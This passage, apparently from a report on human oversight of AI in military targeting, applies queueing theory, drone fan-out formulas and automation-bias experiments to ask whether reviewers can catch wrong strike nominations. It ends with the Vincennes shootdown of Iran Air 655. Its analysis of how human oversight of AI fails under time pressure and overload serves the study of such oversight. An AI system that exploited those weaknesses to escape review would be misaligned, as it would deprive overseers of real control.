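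Seven reviewers could handle 6.9 hours of work per hour if nominations arrived evenly and each took exactly ten minutes. In practice, several arrive together or one takes half an hour, and a backlog forms. Only spare capacity can clear it, and seven reviewers have almost none. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because reviewers can't save idle time for later.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

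average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average time per review

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of time reviewers are busy, and c² measures how much review times vary. The first factor is 1 when reviewers are busy half the time, 2.3 at 70%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At 100%, the average wait grows without limit.

This formula treats the staff as a single server. A related textbook formula covers several reviewers who share one queue. For the illustration above, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, it gives these long-run averages:

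| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | Under 1 minute |
| 9 | 77% | About 2 minutes |
| 8 | 87% | About 6 minutes |
| 7 | 99% | Almost 3 hours |
| 6 | Over 100% | No limit; the backlog grows by 136 nominations a day |

Cutting the number of reviewers from ten to nine adds about a minute to the wait, but cutting it from eight to seven adds nearly three hours. A commander who reduced the staff one person at a time would therefore see little sign of a problem until the cut to seven. The waits would be even longer if the software issued its nominations in batches.

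Real staffs may never build up a three-hour queue, because people under pressure can shorten the review instead. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, when many cases are waiting, each minute spent on one delays all the others, so a rational reviewer examines only the riskier outputs and spends less time even on those. Naito cites evidence from patent offices. When promotion cut the hours that examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. This is only indirect evidence about targeting, because patent examiners don't work under fire and courts can reverse their mistakes, but they are trained professionals with a legal duty to check.

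Overload may also cause further overload. In 2012, Savla and Frazzoli modelled operators who complete tasks more slowly when their workload is high, work that *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) draws on. Some engineers have responded with software that rations the operator's attention. In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022), the software can advise an operator to rest, skip a task, or review it normally or with extra care. The right advice depends partly on the penalty for keeping other tasks waiting. It should also depend on whether the operator is in the loop, where skipping a nomination prevents an attack, or on the loop, where skipping it amounts to approval.

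### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

An operator who supervises several drones also has a queue, made up of the vehicles that need attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably when left alone. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore its performance. For example, if a drone can fly unattended for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of work, one operator can handle five drones, because eight minutes is just enough time to attend to the other four.

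Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list what has to be true for this to work. Each vehicle must get attention the moment it needs it, and the operator must never be idle while one is waiting and must always turn to the right one. They argue that these assumptions cannot hold. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

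fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help or is busy with another. If each drone in the illustration waits two minutes, the result falls from five to three.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Each person used one of four displays, ranging from a table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Waits averaged 35 seconds when a drone was in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem.

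Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest, 36%, with the most automated version, in which the operator was on the loop. The computer handled arming and firing, but people still overlooked drones whose plans had gone wrong. In another version, the computer warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Some participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

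The percentages are rough. Only three people used each display, none of them had operational experience with drones, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as an upper limit and warn against applying the results to other tasks.

Fan-out is also difficult to use for oversight of weapons because it depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If that means staying on course and reaching the target on time, a fan-out of five doesn't show whether the operator could judge five attacks. Suppose each engagement needs a ten-minute check of the target and its surroundings. Interaction time is then at least ten minutes, and with the same eight minutes of neglect time the formula gives a fan-out of at most 1.8, so the operator can't properly supervise even two drones that attack in every cycle.

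### The errors left after review

Hurry matters mainly because a reviewer in a hurry is likely to miss more. How much harm this does depends on three rates. The share of nominations that are wrong is e, the share of those errors that reviewers catch is d, and the share of correct nominations that they reject by mistake is f. Among the nominations they approve, the share that is wrong is then:

e(1 − d) ÷ [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

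The numerator is the number of wrong nominations that pass review, and the denominator is the total number that pass. The following example compares a weak review with a strong one for 1,000 nominations, with e at 10% and f at 5%.

| | Reviewers catch 30% of errors | Reviewers catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations approved | 70 | 20 |
| Correct nominations approved | 855 | 855 |
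| Correct nominations rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Share of approved nominations that are wrong | 7.6% | 2.3% |

Without review, the share of errors would be 10%, so the weak review achieves fairly little for the work of thirty people. It is still better than rejecting at random. An officer who rejected every third nomination without looking would reject wrong and correct ones at the same rate (d = f), and the share of errors among the rest would stay at 10%. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of careful review. Review lowers the share of errors only if reviewers reject wrong nominations at a higher rate than correct ones.

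A lower error rate can also hide a larger number of wrongful attacks. Naito counts undetected errors by multiplying the number of nominations by the error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss, which gives 20 a day for the strong review above. If a better system halved the error rate to 5% but produced 2,000 nominations a day, the same staff would have half the time for each. If they then caught only 30% of the errors, wrong approvals would rise to 70 a day.

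Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before, and that some errors survive any amount of review. This seems realistic for targeting. If the sensors missed a family in the basement, a reviewer who looks at the same images for an hour will probably miss them too, and so will a second reviewer who sees only those images. Researchers can measure in experiments how many errors people catch when they check automated advice. A targeting system's error rate is harder to establish, because someone has to find out afterwards who was in the building.

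### Whether speed makes oversight impossible

People who doubt that oversight can survive in fast wars argue that machines act faster than people can react, so nobody can supervise them directly. Liu and Xu (2025) make roughly this argument in *Human-controllable AI*, though they still want humans to keep ultimate authority. For military AI, skeptics add that a force that waits for its officers will lose to one that does not.

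The time available for human review depends largely on who sets the pace. An incoming attack can force the tempo, as in the Red Sea. In other cases the commander chooses it, through the plan or the rate at which they let software nominate targets.

Where circumstances force a fast pace, the missile calculation largely supports the sceptics. The crew has no time to decide anything after detecting a fast enough missile, and even 9 to 15 seconds allow only a simple decision. But before the attack, the crew can decide whether to switch the defences to automatic, which directions and speeds the system should treat as hostile, and when to switch it off because an airliner is due. Ousborne (1993) described a similar approach to ship defence, in which more automation shortens the reaction time and command staff direct and monitor the whole system.

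Judgements made in advance work best in simple surroundings. The ICRC notes that forces generally use existing autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or excluded, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and often under supervision. It also sees a trend towards loosening these constraints. Below a busy air route, a crew would have the same few seconds to make a much harder decision, and a rule they had set in advance might be wrong within hours.

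The sceptics' case is much weaker when a military chooses its own tempo. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, a rate widely cited for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure applies only if one person makes every decision, one after another, around the clock. Ten reviewers working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes per strike, or about ten minutes if they spent 70% of their time reviewing. The rate is demanding, but a staff of thirty could handle it if each nomination needed one reviewer for ten minutes.

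However, if a single commander has to approve every strike personally, 86 seconds is the limit. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore define capacity as the attention of the scarcest group of reviewers. Hiring more analysts doesn't help when every strike has to wait for one lawyer. The force can train more lawyers, delegate some approvals or plan fewer strikes.

A military doesn't have to review a thousand targets on the day it strikes them. Even when a commander has a good military reason to hit many depots and bridges at once, before the enemy can react, analysts may have known about most of them for months and can examine them one by one in advance. That leaves only a check for recent changes, such as refugees sheltering under a bridge. Such early review isn't possible for a mobile launcher that software found twenty minutes ago.

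Naito argues more generally that adding reviewers cannot work for ever. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the staff postpones overload by only 2.6 years. He limits this argument to institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, and excludes those that control their own caseload. A targeting staff mostly controls its own caseload, because its commander can tell the software to nominate fewer targets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down or pause its less important work, or the organisation must add reviewers.

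*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classes insufficient reaction time and late notification as failures of process and workflow, and lists fatigue and overload separately as failures of the human component. On this classification, a shortage of time is partly a design fault. *Operationalising human control*, a Grounded Curiosity article on autonomous weapons, concludes that forces may need to design and use these weapons so that they operate at human speed.

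An article in War on the Rocks favors faster oversight. It says that no military can keep its present review process and also get the full benefit of AI, and it proposes using AI to look for precedents, flag political risks and generate arguments against each nomination. This could raise the share of errors caught without lengthening the review. But the article acknowledges that questioning the AI's reasoning can use up the time the AI saved, and Naito objects that someone still has to check the AI's review.

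The best argument against slowing down for review is that people also die during delays, both the force's own troops and civilians within range of the enemy's rockets. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) models this conflict mathematically. An operator decides more accurately with more time, but the cases still in the queue lose value. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander, responsible for scores of deaths, who is about to leave a compound for an unknown destination. A strike now would probably wreck secret ceasefire talks, but waiting might mean losing him.

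The consequences of delay also make it harder to distinguish a forced tempo from a chosen one. In an artillery duel, neither side's commander has chosen to have only a few minutes before the guns move. Asking what would probably happen if the review took ten minutes longer can help classify such a case.

Suppose ten more minutes of review would lower the chance that an approved strike is wrong from 7.6% to 2.3%, and that a wrong strike kills four civilians. The extra review then saves about 0.2 lives per strike on average. If the targets are launchers, and one in fifty escapes during those minutes and goes on to kill ten people, the delay causes about as many deaths as the review prevents. If one in five escapes, the delay causes about ten times as many deaths as the review prevents. Delaying a strike on an ammunition depot that can't move and isn't about to supply an attack causes almost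 none.

A commander could not lawfully use this sum to settle a real doubt about whether a target is military, because the presumption of civilian status holds even when the averages favour a strike. The sum is more useful for deciding which nominations to review first. It also depends on figures that armed forces seldom publish, including how many targets escaped during a review and what those targets did next, so it is hard for outsiders to check a claim that waiting would have led to deaths.

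## Experiments on people using automated advice

The value of a review depends on how many wrong nominations the reviewers catch and how many correct ones they reject. Armed forces rarely publish either figure, but experimenters can measure both because they know which advice is wrong. The terms over-reliance and under-reliance mean much the same as automation bias and algorithm aversion, and are common in this research and in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI. An experiment that measures only under-reliance can be misleading, because a person who always obeys the software would show none and still be no use as a reviewer. The same is true of measuring only over-reliance when a person always ignores the software.

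### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory international relations course and earned bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total for finishing the survey. About 45% of those invited finished it.

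Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten rounds with limits of 10 or 7 seconds. In the last five, which were harder, the picture completely hid one of the three features.

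After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters told them either that this adviser had completed extensive testing and training or that it was still going through them. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it.

For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in those rounds could check the advice against the picture.

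| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was correct. The 8.3% and 18.2% are about twice as high because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice, 870 across both groups. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, beliefs about AI and background in AI, but the adjustment makes hardly any difference. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in 20 of about 258 rounds, or 7.8%, and the civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18.0%. The higher rates are the relevant ones for an officer who has a wrong nomination on the screen.

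Even these figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, about the same as guessing. If those scores held in the timed rounds, the cadets gave in to roughly one in nine wrong corrections and the civilians to one in three. These estimates are rough because the timed rounds were harder.

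The figure of about 45% for rejecting correct advice is much less informative. Kahn and colleagues write that they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer. But the totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to what the design would produce if every easier round with AI advice were counted. About 258 of the cadets' rounds would then have had correct advice, and the cadets kept their answer in 229 of them. People who are right three-quarters of the time are unlikely to disagree with correct advice that often. Most of these "rejections" were probably cadets keeping an answer that the AI had just confirmed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about following wrong advice but poor evidence about algorithm aversion, including the finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

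Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their adjusted analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the civilians in being American, mostly male and better at the task, and they answered three years later, in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is a fair argument about identifying the pictures, but it is less convincing about responding to the advice, since people's trust in AI may have changed a good deal in those three years.

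The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians did to what they were told about the adviser. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians made no such distinction. (The summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, with a similar gap between the groups.) Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But chance determined whether the advice was right, whatever the description, so believing the description did not help anyone identify aircraft. With a real system, relying on the description would help only if it were accurate.

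The experimenters could not measure omission errors, which are failures to act on something the software has not flagged, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. They also could not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the rounds varied in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible.

### Knowing a little about AI

The civilians came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It used the same aircraft task with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Across all kinds of advice, participants changed 23% of their answers.

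Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by how much they knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. After AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. In their interpretation, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too readily, and people who know a lot are more selective about when to trust it.

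The curve is not a good measure of automation bias, because changing an answer is often right. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right during practice, so many had good reason to listen to someone else. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both questions about AI correctly. There is better evidence that knowledge helps among people who did badly during practice. Their accuracy in using the advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

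Governments promise training to counter automation bias, but if the curve is real, a short introduction to AI could make officers more willing to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time, however, and did not follow anyone as they learned about AI.

People's confidence in their own ability also had an effect. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The West Point results suggest that soldiers doing this job may differ considerably from the general public, though Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect a difference.

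### Advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people and one with 423. Participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

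When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In the first, 72.1% of initial identifications were correct, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than random guessing. Using a humanlike robot that talked made only a small difference. People reversed their answer in 65.1% of disagreements even when the machine gave its advice in a text box.

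These rates are much higher than those at West Point, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. Another likely reason is that their participants had only their memory to rely on. They could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone. Those who gave in had also been less confident at the start, at 49 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. An officer who sees a target's position and a score, but not the data behind the score, is in a similar situation, and more time with the same screen may not help much.

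Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. They do think people took it seriously, because participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on a question that has no correct answer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command post with a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. After their first choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets changed their choice (49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed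 it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice.

No cadets in this experiment answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the change in their answers may have come from being asked again. The result is still relevant to targeting, because commanders also have to use judgement to decide whether civilian harm would be excessive compared with a military advantage. They can't check an adviser's recommendation on that against a photograph.

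Surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, measure what US cadets and military personnel think about AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, some of the groups surveyed trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how forces should use and oversee it. The surveys don't show how the same people would perform with a queue of nominations to review.

### What people miss when the software is silent

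The early research on automation bias came from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, and that those with the computer had a much lower response rate than those who relied on their instruments alone.

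*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports on people who faced exactly the same events with and without an automated aid. Having the aid caused at least some of the omission errors, in which people missed events, and general complacency could not explain those errors. But people performed modestly better with the aid on all the events that it handled correctly.

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. Suppose it raises the share of events people handle correctly by 5 percentage points when it works and lowers that share by 40 points when it fails. It then does more good than harm if it fails in fewer than one in nine events. If the events it fails on are the most dangerous ones, it would have to fail less often.

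Automation can mislead professional pilots too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of highly automated airliners simulated flights with opportunities for omission errors and commission errors (following wrong advice). When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who sincerely reports having checked a second source may therefore be mistaken, so investigators would need a record from the system.

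An operator may make a commission error by not looking at the other instruments, by looking and deciding that they must be wrong, or by looking without taking in what they show. More time for review mostly helps with the first. An officer who already believes the software can look at contrary evidence for another ten minutes and still explain it away.

Research on long watches is older than research on automated advice. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps for up to two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Mackworth was interested in radar operators, and his task resembles the work of a supervisor whose machine rarely fails. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) suggests on philosophical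 grounds that judgement may be a finite resource. Mackworth's results support a similar claim about attention, though watching a dial requires much less judgement than approving a strike.

The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment also overlooked problems. But they worked for similar lengths of time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of a long watch and a heavy workload.

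A very reliable system may make automation bias worse. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who rarely sees a mistake has much less reason to keep checking than one who sees mistakes every day.

### Time pressure and high stakes

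In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate to consult. Half the images in each session had a time limit, so the experiment varied time pressure separately from AI advice.

Overall, the experts did better with the AI, which also softened the effect of time pressure on their accuracy. But wrong advice replaced correct judgements at a rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% that earlier medical studies had found. The time limit did not make this more frequent. It did make the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved closer to the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues describe a measure of reliance:

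reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Reliance is scored from 0, when the expert ignores the AI's advice, to 1, when the expert adopts it completely. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the expert settles on 50%, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. Experts relied on the AI more when they had a time limit, and the difference was statistically significant. Some reliance was justified, since the AI improved the estimates overall. More experienced experts relied on it less.

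Everyone in the experiment worked alone first and then with the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The order does not affect the comparison between timed and untimed images, which was made within each session. A time limit on an image also creates less pressure than a missile warning, and 28 specialists in one branch of medicine are a small group to generalise from.

Earlier studies disagree about how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on it more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less, and they suggest that the effect depends on the task. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance as robust and uses it to check a new measure of reliance. Programmers had either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, with 20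 participants under each time limit. This is a reasonable way to check a measure, but it assumes the effect and so can't be independent evidence for it. Programmers who rely more on AI tools also don't necessarily make more mistakes.

The timing of advice also matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared several kinds of assistance, including advice that people saw before they made their own decision. Under time pressure, people over-relied on this early advice more than on other kinds and also answered faster. Without time pressure, the difference did not appear. A busy officer who sees the advice first may therefore save the most time but catch the fewest errors.

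In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer, but their reliance on the AI was no more appropriate. They tended to defer more to wrong advice, although the difference was not statistically significant. Across the whole experiment, people who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's wrong advice and also more of its correct advice. This fits the idea that extra time for review makes people more independent of the software without necessarily making them better at telling when it is wrong. But the participants chose how long to deliberate, and they may have spent longer on cases they already found difficult.

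### From the laboratory to combat

The cadets' 8.3% leaves out the rounds in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI, so it is the wrong figure to use for the share of wrong nominations an officer would let through in the formula for errors left after review. If the practice score of 77% carried over, the cadets would have started out wrong in about 23% of the rounds with wrong advice and switched to the wrong answer in another 8%, ending up wrong in roughly 31%. An officer and a targeting system can also share a mistake, for instance when both misidentify a bus in a blurred image as a lorry.

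Errors would probably be more common in combat than in these experiments, for several reasons. Participants at West Point and in the drone simulation gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a nomination usually sees the software's conclusion first. About half the AI's opinions in both experiments were wrong or random. A system that armed forces adopt should be right far more often, so its users would have fewer chances to learn caution. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to produce the boredom or exhaustion of a night shift.

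Other differences could make an officer less prone to error than the participants in these experiments. An officer may know the district, have a second source or be able to ask a colleague, and few real targets require an answer in seven seconds. The officer also has a legal duty and may face an inquiry. But pilots and pathologists have professional duties too, and they still made automation errors in the simulations.

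Organisations influence these errors in ways that experiments on individuals miss. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force could instruct personnel, through its standard procedures, to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who then approves a wrong nomination may be following instructions, and training that officer about automation bias would not solve the problem.

The laboratory results are therefore better for comparing arrangements than for predicting error rates in a war. They indicate that people follow wrong advice more readily when they can't check it, and that a time limit can increase their reliance on advice even where it doesn't increase the number of mistakes. A headquarters that wants to know how many errors its own officers catch would have to test them on its own system.

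### Remedies with measured effects

In another flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews and trained some of them about automation bias. The training reduced commission errors, in which people follow an automated instruction that their instruments contradict, but not omission errors, in which they miss something the automation failed to flag.

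Having a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. This should worry a commander who plans to catch mistakes by having two officers approve each nomination, especially if both look at the same screen. However, two people who work separately from different sources may well catch more than a crew that shares a cockpit.

When Mosier and colleagues held their pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that an order can make pilots feel accountable.

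Explaining an AI's advice can lead people to make more mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who worked without them. A written account of the AI's reasoning increased these mistakes further, while highlighting within the text had no measurable effect. This is a concern with language models, which can give fluent reasons for almost any recommendation. Better explanations might still help. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues concludes that designs work best when they get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

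Some evidence supports delaying the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think analytically before they accept an answer, reduced overtrust. They suggest that requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, might also help in decisions about killing, but they did not test either measure. The finding that people under time pressure over-rely on early advice also supports delay. Both measures would take some of an officer's time, so they would be hard to use against an incoming missile but easier to use against a depot.

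There is weaker evidence that information about accuracy helps. The cadets relied less on an adviser that was still in testing, but the comparable civilians did not. Holbrook and colleagues' robot told every participant that it was fallible, and most deferred to it anyway. Because every participant received the warning, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped. A warning about a particular nomination, such as a note that the photograph is three days old, would give an officer something to check, but none of these experiments tested one.

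## Accident investigations in air defence and missile warning

Accident investigators start from the damage and work backwards through recordings, wreckage and interviews, whereas experimenters decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Investigators can't determine how often crews make a mistake, but they can trace one mistake through a whole team that had real missiles and a few minutes to decide.

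### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had unusually good evidence because the ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers, displays and weapons, had recorded the aircraft's movements second by second and the buttons that many of the operators pressed. Investigators could compare these recordings with what the crew remembered.

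Much depended on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Times in the table are Iranian local time, and distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
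| 10:17 | Aircraft over the Bandar Abbas runway, 47 miles away at 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor announced a Mode II code and a possible F-14 fighter; another operator tagged the track as an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
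| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles and 11,230 feet, then 14 miles and 12,000 feet | Rogers began to hear that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key five seconds into the minute; the identification supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, 445 knots and a descent |

The Mode II code was probably a genuine one from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected the Airbus as it left the runway, but the area his IFF set was checking didn't move with it. For almost 90 seconds, that area stayed over Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The main Aegis computers, which match each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the Airbus.

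The altitude error is harder to explain. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily until the missiles hit. Yet a petty officer whose console displayed the altitude kept reporting a descent, and three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. Medical officers whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that men convinced of an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered that the petty officer may have called out the falling range and been misheard, or may have confused range with altitude when reading his screen.

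These reports reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. A glance at the right console would have been enough to check them, but the large screens in front of him could not show altitude, and he was using his own screen to follow the Iranian gunboats the ship was fighting. He relied on his chief adviser on air defence, who had a readout directly in front of him but didn't use it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

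Rogers had moved this officer, his best in air defence, into the advisory position and left a less experienced officer to coordinate the ship's air defence. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought this removed a second check on the reports. The tapes show the coordinator struggling with the firing sequence, repeatedly pressing "engage" before selecting a weapon, while another operator asked the system more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles.

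The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew concluded that the aircraft was a regular civilian flight, and the captain judged it no threat to his own ship. The two men said they had reported their conclusion to an officer, who did not recall hearing it, and the inquiry's timeline contains no message passing it to the Vincennes.

Rogers also took the aircraft's failure to answer warnings as a reason to shoot, although the warnings were meant to protect innocent aircraft. The Vincennes had broadcast eight, five of them on a military distress frequency. Crews of US ships arriving in the Gulf had been briefed that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on that frequency. The other three warnings, on the civilian distress frequency, gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The Sides then gave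 a last warning on the civilian frequency. Fogarty thought that the pilots were probably not listening because they were busy with their climb.

The inquiry does not support some later retellings that credit Aegis with correctly identifying an airliner. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, which fitted an airliner, but the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed the civilian routes. The aircraft was labelled "assumed enemy" because standing orders prescribed that label for every track originating in Iran. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identifying the type of aircraft was still a matter for human judgement. Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied solely on the system's data.

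Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft much as he treated an F-14. Both supported the decision to fire, given what Rogers had heard.

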